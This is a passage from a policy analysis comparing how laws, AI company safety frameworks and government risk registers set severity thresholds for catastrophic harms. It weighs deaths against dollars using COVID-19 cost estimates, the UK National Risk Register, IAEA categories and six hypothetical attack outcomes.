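| $20 million | $400 million | $1 billion | No, exactly equal |
| $21.5 million (health department, high) | $430 million | $1.03 billion | Yes |
| $100 million | $2 billion | $2.6 billion | Yes |

A developer can grade deaths and damage on separate scales and give the event the higher of the two grades. As an invented example, grade 1 could cover fewer than 10 deaths or less than $100 million in damage, grade 2 up to 100 deaths or $1 billion, and grade 3 up to 1,000 deaths or $10 billion. The attack gets grade 2 on both scales, so its overall grade is 2, and it would still be 2 if the attack had done no damage.

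Either-or floors are the simplest version of the worst-score method, with one dividing line on each scale. They miss an event that falls just below both floors. A weighted sum, which adds each harm as a fraction of its floor, would count that event. With two kinds of harm, the sum can't be more than twice the larger fraction, so any event it counts must be at least halfway to one of the floors. The exchange rates between deaths and money implied by the definitions differ by a factor of ten, so where a developer sets the floors matters more than whether it adds the harms together.

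The worst-score method is probably the best of the three for triggering safeguards. Forecasts of harm are rarely accurate to within a factor of two, so a sum adds little real precision. Separate grades also show whether to expect casualties or disruption, which a dollar total hides. A sum is still useful for an event close to both floors, as long as the developer publishes its rate for converting deaths into dollars.

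### What counts as the cost of a pandemic

Besides setting an exchange rate between deaths and money, analysts have to decide which harms to include. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Their *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”* breaks this into four parts. *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022), a revision of their estimate by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), also arrived at about $16 trillion, but with very different parts.

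| Cost to the United States, in trillions of dollars | Cutler and Summers | IFP |
|---|---|---|
| Lost economic output | 7.6 | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| Deaths | 4.4 | 3.3 to 6.5 |
| Lasting illness | 2.6 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Mental health | 1.6 | 2.3 to 6.3 |
| Lost schooling | – | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| Relief spending (resources used and side effects of taxes) | – | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| Total | About 16 | About 16 (range 10 to 22) |

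The matching totals are largely a coincidence. The economy recovered faster than forecasters expected in 2020, which removed at least $5 trillion from the total. Higher mental health costs and the two added categories roughly made up the difference. Cutler and Summers calculated mental health costs by multiplying 79 million affected adults by $20,000 for a single year. IFP used the same $20,000 but assumed the harm lasted two years and counted each condition in full for people with several.

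Other researchers' estimates differ even for single rows. USC Schaeffer's *COVID-19's total cost to the economy in US will reach $14 trillion* puts lost output alone at $14 trillion through 2023, at least five times IFP's figure. Estimates for the deaths vary almost as much. Viscusi values 1.12 million US deaths at $11.4 million each, for a total of $12.7 trillion. *Assessing the impact of one million COVID-19 deaths in America* (Silva, Goosby and Reid, 2023) puts the loss from a million deaths at $3.57 trillion, including the effect on national income.

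Age explains part of the gap. Most people who died of COVID-19 were old, and IFP valued each year of healthy life they lost at about $500,000 instead of giving every death the same value. Viscusi says that adjusting for age would cut the cost of the deaths by about half. But IFP also notes that a standard value per death is appropriate when nobody knows who will die. A developer setting a threshold doesn't know who will die, so it has good reason to leave age out.

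In both $16 trillion estimates, deaths account for only about a quarter to a third of the cost. A scale that counted only deaths would miss most of the harm in these estimates, even for one of the deadliest events of the past century, but it would still put the pandemic in the right band. IFP's lowest total is 10,000 times SB 53's money floor, and more than a million Americans died. A developer can therefore recognize pandemic-class harm without settling the dollar value of a death. That value matters for smaller events, such as a chemical attack with dozens of victims or a dirty bomb with a large cleanup bill.

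### What dollar totals distort

Dollar measures give more weight to rich places. The same explosion destroys more dollars' worth of property in Manhattan than in a poor city, and scaling the value of a death by income adds to the bias. In a country with a tenth of US income, 1,000 deaths valued at $1.4 million each would count as $1.4 billion, less than a third as much as the $5 billion dirty bomb that killed nobody. Using one value for every death removes the bias from income scaling, but property damage still counts for more in rich places.

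The evidence behind the method also doesn't extend to large death tolls. OHE's *Two numbers, one decision*, an analysis of deaths from climate change, objects that economists derive the value of a statistical life from small changes in risk, whereas mass deaths are a large change. Viscusi makes a related point, that people would pay less per unit of risk for a very large reduction because they would run out of money. But that limit on what people can pay is no reason to think that a million deaths are less than a million times as bad as one. They could be more than a million times as bad if they left hospitals and governments unable to function.

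Fear and lost trust mostly don't appear in the totals. IFP left out the loss of social trust, the exhaustion of health workers and the disruption of children's development, partly because such harms are hard to measure. Fear adds to an economic estimate only when it changes what people do, such as when they stay away from a district or stop flying. This omission is serious for dirty bombs and for attacks like the anthrax letters, where fear was much of the harm, and it is another reason to grade kinds of harm separately.

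Totals can also count the same loss twice. The amount people would pay to avoid dying already reflects the income they would lose, so adding the lost wages of the dead counts that income again. The error is fairly small, because the value of a statistical life is usually about ten times a worker's lifetime earnings, according to Viscusi. The error can be much larger for contaminated property. A building's price depends on the rent it will earn, so adding the fall in price to the lost rent may nearly double the estimated damage. For health, the OECD warns against counting illness and death twice but says the total should include the cost of treatment.

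Compensation to the victims of an attack is a transfer rather than a separate cost. IFP excluded $3.8 trillion of pandemic relief for the same reason, because the cash moved from future taxpayers to people at the time. IFP counted only the resources the government used and the side effects of taxation.

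## Applying both groupings to the same cases

The definitions in laws and company policies are easiest to compare when they all have to classify the same events. Here are six hypothetical ones, with only their outcomes specified:

- **Dirty bomb:** 5 deaths and $10 billion in cleanup costs
- **Small chemical attack:** 40 deaths
- **Large chemical attack:** 400 deaths
- **Outbreak:** a deliberately released contagious disease kills 2 million people
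- **Failed biological attempt:** nobody falls ill
- **Cyberattack:** 20 deaths and $50 billion in losses

We assume that an AI model gave the attackers expert-level help each time, that each event was a single incident, and that no survivors were injured.

### Six events under four rules

The simplest rule counts any event involving a CBRN weapon. SB 53 requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through one of the routes it lists. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The last rule, adapted from Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, requires harm comparable to or worse than that caused by COVID-19.

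| Event | Any CBRN weapon | SB 53 floor and routes | OpenAI's severe-harm floor | COVID-19-scale floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty bomb | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Small chemical attack | Yes | No | No | No |
| Large chemical attack | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outbreak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Failed biological attempt | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cyberattack | No | Only if the model ran the attack itself | No | No |

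The two chemical attacks get different results under SB 53 only because the example leaves out injuries. The Tokyo subway attack severely injured almost four people for each one it killed. At that ratio, the small attack would seriously injure about 150 people and easily pass SB 53's threshold. The large one would kill or seriously injure about 1,900 people, which is close to OpenAI's threshold of "thousands".

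The dirty bomb probably meets SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold, because cleanup cost is a normal measure of property damage. Even if only a fifth of that cost counted, the damage would be $2 billion. The dirty bomb ranks above the large chemical attack if each victim is counted as $20 million in damage, as SB 53's thresholds imply, but not if each is counted as roughly $100 million, as OpenAI's floor implies.

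The CBRN rule fails most clearly on the cyberattack, which it excludes even though the attack outranks the large chemical attack at every exchange rate between dollars and deaths that these definitions imply. Even at $100 million per death, the cyberattack's losses are equivalent to 500 deaths. The other three rules would also exclude it if a person directed each step.

Even the outbreak might not pass the COVID-19 test, because COVID-19 caused more than seven times as many deaths and it is unclear how close the death tolls must be to count as "comparable". A strict reading would exclude an epidemic deadlier than three-quarters of those on Cirillo and Taleb's historical list. The outbreak is more likely to qualify under Anthropic's actual threshold, which concerns what a weapon could do, because a disease that killed 2 million people before governments contained it might have killed many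 more.

Only the CBRN rule counts the failed attempt. This is an advantage because about two-thirds of the attacks in START's data caused no known deaths from the agent. A failed attempt can also be evidence of greater danger than a successful attack. Suppose the attempt had a one in 100 chance of starting the outbreak that kills 2 million. Its expected toll would have been 20,000 deaths, 50 times the toll of the large chemical attack. A harm floor could count such attempts if it applied to harm that might have happened, but someone would have to estimate that probability.

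### The four jobs compared

A minimum level of harm is a better starting point than weapon type for setting a framework's scope. It can include the cyberattack and exclude weapons that could never hurt more than a few people, though developers still need a list of routes to harm to keep the work manageable.

Weapon type is better than scale of harm for organizing tests. No test question can separate an attack that kills 40 people from one that kills 400, because the difference may come from the size of the crowd, the weather or the speed of medical care.

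The Frontier Model Forum describes two separate thresholds. A developer first checks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, and then whether its safeguards make it acceptable to release. Grouping by weapon type suits the first check, but the release decision depends on severity, because the same safeguard leaves very different amounts of risk. If safeguards cut an attack's chance of success from certainty to one in 1,000, expected deaths are 0.4 for the large chemical attack and 2,000 for the outbreak.

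Reports need both groupings. A hospital can use the weapon type to decide which treatments to stock, and the likely scale to decide how much of each. A single CBRN entry leaves out too much, as Chin's risk profiles show. Chin describes AI risks along seven dimensions and gives CBRN just one profile, in which harm follows a "linear" path and stays mostly with those directly involved. Neither would be true of the outbreak. Chin lists mass injury and loss of life as the consequence for CBRN, which is also a poor fit for the dirty bomb and doesn't describe the failed attempt at all.

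### The case for weapon type

Developers can classify a case by weapon type before anyone gets hurt, and the labels are clear to staff. An employee who reviews a suspicious conversation can usually recognize that it concerns a chemical weapon and pass it to the right specialist, but would struggle to say whether the user was likely to kill 40 people or 400.

Many safeguards also work against only one type of weapon. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can help stop someone from making a virus, but radioactive material needs other protections, such as better locks. A developer that knew only the size of the threat wouldn't know which safeguard to use.

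But the label doesn't show how much protection is enough. A developer that used its strictest filter for all four types would block a lot of legitimate science to prevent events like the dirty bomb. If it used a looser filter for all of them, it would protect too little against the outbreak. Separate thresholds for the four types would help, but the biological threshold would still cover too wide a range of harm.

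### The case for harm magnitude

Safety frameworks exist to prevent severe harm, so it makes sense for severity to determine when their strictest rules apply. If a developer has money for only one more set of tests, the CBRN label gives the dirty bomb and the outbreak equal priority, while ranking by potential harm puts the outbreak first. A harm criterion also covers weapons that nobody has listed, such as Kallenborn's drone swarm.

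Severity is difficult to use for grouping because it is a forecast, and even forecasters with nothing to gain can be badly wrong. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gave failure of the water supply the lowest of five impact grades. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives it the highest, because further analysis found much larger effects on essential services. Insurers have a financial reason to get such estimates right, but the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance think tank, reports that the potential scale and uncertainty of CBRN losses limit how much insurers can cover.

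A company with a model to release has a reason to want a low estimate. Suppose it calculates a death toll by multiplying five factors, such as the number of people exposed and the share of them who die, and the evidence for each factor would also support a figure half as large. Each lower figure might look reasonable by itself, but choosing all five divides the estimate by 2⁵, or 32. An estimate of 1,600 deaths would fall to 50, which doesn't meet SB 53's requirement of more than 50.

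Companies can dismiss a risk more easily when it is defined by scale of harm than by weapon type. A company that drops a weapon type from its framework, as Anthropic did with radiological and nuclear weapons, has to publish a new list, and critics will notice. A company can also dismiss a risk by estimating few deaths, but that estimate may appear only in an internal assessment.

Outside experts could set severity grades in advance for whole classes of ability, such as helping to turn a contagious disease into a weapon. A developer that wanted a lower grade would have to persuade the experts with evidence. The grades could still be wrong, but the developer couldn't change them on its own just before a launch.

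### How the UK grades attacks by scale

The UK register already combines the two groupings. It is the public version of a classified assessment in which officials score each risk for likelihood and impact. The impact score is based on seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, economic damage and disruption of essential services. The table shows the UK government's example bands for deaths and cost, with the six hypothetical events added.

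| Impact grade | Deaths | Economic cost | Where the six events fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | Dirty bomb, by deaths |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions | Small chemical attack; cyberattack, by deaths |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | – |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | Billions | Large chemical attack; dirty bomb, by cost |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions | Outbreak; cyberattack, by cost |

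The failed attempt gets no grade because it did no harm. The overall grade for the others depends on how officials combine the scores. The 2026 guide describes impact as driven by the most severe consequences, which is close to the worst-score method. On that basis, the cyberattack would be catastrophic and the dirty bomb significant, although both fall below OpenAI's floor.

The register also divides CBRN attacks by scale. In the 2025 edition, larger attacks had an average impact of 5, medium ones 3 and smaller ones 2. The estimated chance of a larger attack within two years was 1–5%, compared with 5–25% for a medium attack and the same for a smaller one. The UK has had two smaller attacks, a radioactive poisoning in London in 2006 and a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, and each killed one person.

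The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, the current edition, came out in July. Its guide still has three entries for CBRN attacks. If the entries are numbered as they were in 2025, larger attacks are still rated catastrophic and smaller ones limited, but medium ones have moved up from moderate to significant.

The same scale also covers cyberattacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the register's new edition rates an attack on a water company's systems as moderate. That places it above a smaller CBRN attack and below a larger one, which a list of weapon types can't show.

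AI developers could use the register's rule for splitting a risk. Officials add another scenario when it would have substantially different impacts or require significantly different planning. Under that rule, contagious and non-contagious diseases would get separate entries because their impacts differ, and so would chemical and biological attacks, because the responses differ.

Officials also grade the worst plausible version of each risk, after discounting highly unlikely variations. A company would find it harder to argue for a lower grade than if officials graded the average outcome. But for a fat-tailed risk such as a pandemic, the variations they discount could account for many of the expected deaths.

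The scale would need more grades at the top, because an attack that killed 1,001 people and the outbreak that killed 2 million would both get a 5. The upper limit for deaths rises fivefold with each grade, so if the pattern continued, the outbreak would be in grade 9. Developers would also have to count deaths worldwide, whereas the register focuses mainly on harm within the UK.

### Grades within a single weapon type

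The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a scale just for radioactive sources, which are the pieces of radioactive material used in medicine, industry and research. Its experts calculated, for each material, how much could kill or permanently injure someone if nobody kept it under control. The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* divides the amount in a source by that dangerous amount:

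- Category 1: at least 1,000 times the dangerous amount
- Category 2: 10 to 1,000 times
- Category 3: 1 to 10 times
- Category 4: one-hundredth of the dangerous amount up to the full amount
- Category 5: less than that, but enough to need regulation

Regulators can adjust the result for factors such as how people use the source, then choose security measures to match. They can do this before any accident or attack because the grade depends mostly on something they can measure. AI developers could likewise grade a model's abilities by properties that limit the possible harm, such as whether the disease it can help someone weaponize is contagious, without having to predict a death toll.

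The IAEA left social and economic damage out of its categories because nobody had developed a way to quantify and compare it across countries, and it treated later cancers as secondary. The categories therefore don't account for the $10 billion cleanup that makes the hypothetical dirty bomb serious. The IAEA says that dispersing even a category 1 source would be unlikely to cause permanent injuries, although the area to clean up could be a square kilometer or more.

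The IAEA acknowledges that the boundaries between its categories rest partly on judgement, and advises against subdividing the categories because that would imply too much precision. AI developers have even less data, so they should also prefer a few wide grades. Regulators can also add together the ratios of sources kept in the same place, and a developer could similarly add up the uplift from successive models, which would expose "risk creep".

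The United States relies less on numbers to classify dangerous disease agents and toxins, which it calls select agents. A 2010 executive order led to a review that shortened the list and created a stricter Tier 1 within it. *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper, puts the resulting list at 66 agents. Tier 1 is for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the "most significant potential for mass casualties" or devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must take extra security measures, such as assessing people before giving them access, according to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012).

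The criteria cover likelihood and severity, and they count disruption as well as deaths, but they include no numbers. Current federal regulations (eCFR) place anthrax in Tier 1 even though it doesn't normally spread between people, so the tier isn't limited to pandemic threats.

The most useful feature for AI is that the tier determines the extra duties, so a laboratory can't avoid them by estimating that its own samples would kill few people. AI developers would similarly find it harder to dispute safeguards if an outside body decided which abilities belonged in the top tier and the safeguards applied automatically.

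The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, based on both danger and legitimate use. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use and has the tightest controls. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities and has lighter controls. Because the schedules reflect how restrictions would affect legitimate work, they don't rank chemicals by how many people they could kill. AI developers have to consider the same effect when an ability that could help an attacker is also useful for designing vaccines.

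The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is on the convention's schedules. The schedules mainly determine what countries must declare and what inspectors may check. AI developers could make the same division by testing for a fixed list of weapon types and adding a general rule for unlisted abilities that could cause at least a set level of harm.
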